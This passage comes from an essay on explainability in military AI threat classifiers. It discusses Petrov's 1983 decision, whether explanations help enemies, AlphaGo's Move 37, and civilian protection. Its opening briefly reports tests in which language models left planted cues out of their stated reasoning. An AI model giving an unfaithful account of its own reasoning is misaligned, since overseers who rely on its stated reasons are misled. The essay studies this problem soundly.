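Current systems do not reliably offer that advantage. The tests that planted cues in questions for language models closely resemble the "ocean-moon" experiment, and the models often left the cue out of their reasoning too. A machine does have one clear advantage over a human witness, because investigators can restore the same software and data, change one input and run it again many times. They cannot rerun Petrov's 1983 decision without his gut feeling to see whether he would have decided differently.

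Unreliable self-knowledge matters less at the moment of decision if the stated reasons can be checked. Petrov's reasons may not have been a faithful account of his thinking, but they were useful because another officer could have checked whether the ground radars had detected anything. A commander can use a machine's reasons in the same way, as long as nobody mistakes them for a record of how the network works.

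### What an enemy could learn

A system that its own side can understand may also be easier for an enemy to predict. Enemy pilots who obtained its explanations, or a sensitivity analysis of it, could learn what to hide. Some supporters of opaque systems would therefore produce no explanations, leaving none for an enemy to steal.

Keeping a system opaque gives only partial protection. An enemy can fly past a ship repeatedly and note when the ship sends warnings or switches on its fire control radar, which reveals something about the classifier without any access to it. The owner may be unaware of a weakness the enemy finds this way, and so unable to fix it. The argument for secrecy applies mainly to stored test results, which might list every weakness in one file. Militaries already protect such files for radars and missiles.

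Explanations shown during an engagement can reveal less if they give the measurement but not the limit. An enemy who captured a console or logs reading "closing above the 450-knot limit" would learn the rule and could fly at 440, whereas "closing at 480 knots" reveals only a speed that the tracked aircraft's pilot already knows. An officer deciding whether to fire mostly needs the measurement, and can learn the limit in training.

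### Advice that nobody would have thought of

Restricting AI to advice that people can understand may also exclude some of its best ideas. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, gives an example from the second game of a 2016 Go match, when the program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Expert commentators thought the move was strange or bad, but later analysis suggested that it won the game. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". A commander who rejects every recommendation she cannot understand can always defend her decisions, but she may give up a decisive advantage.

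His argument concerns plans, such as where to move forces, and applies poorly to identifying threats. A plan can succeed because the enemy did not expect it, but being unexpected does not make a classification more likely to be correct. AlphaGo also had much better feedback than a threat classifier could get. A later version played 4.9 million games against itself, each with a clear winner, while real attacks on warships are rare and nobody can replay them.

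A network might still detect a real sign of attack that no officer would recognise. If it labels an apparent airliner "hostile" and nobody can tell why, the label is a reason to check further, and a commander with two minutes can query the aircraft again or ask another ship what its radar shows. If those checks find nothing, the aircraft looks civilian apart from the label, and the Protocol resolves that kind of doubt in favour of civilians.
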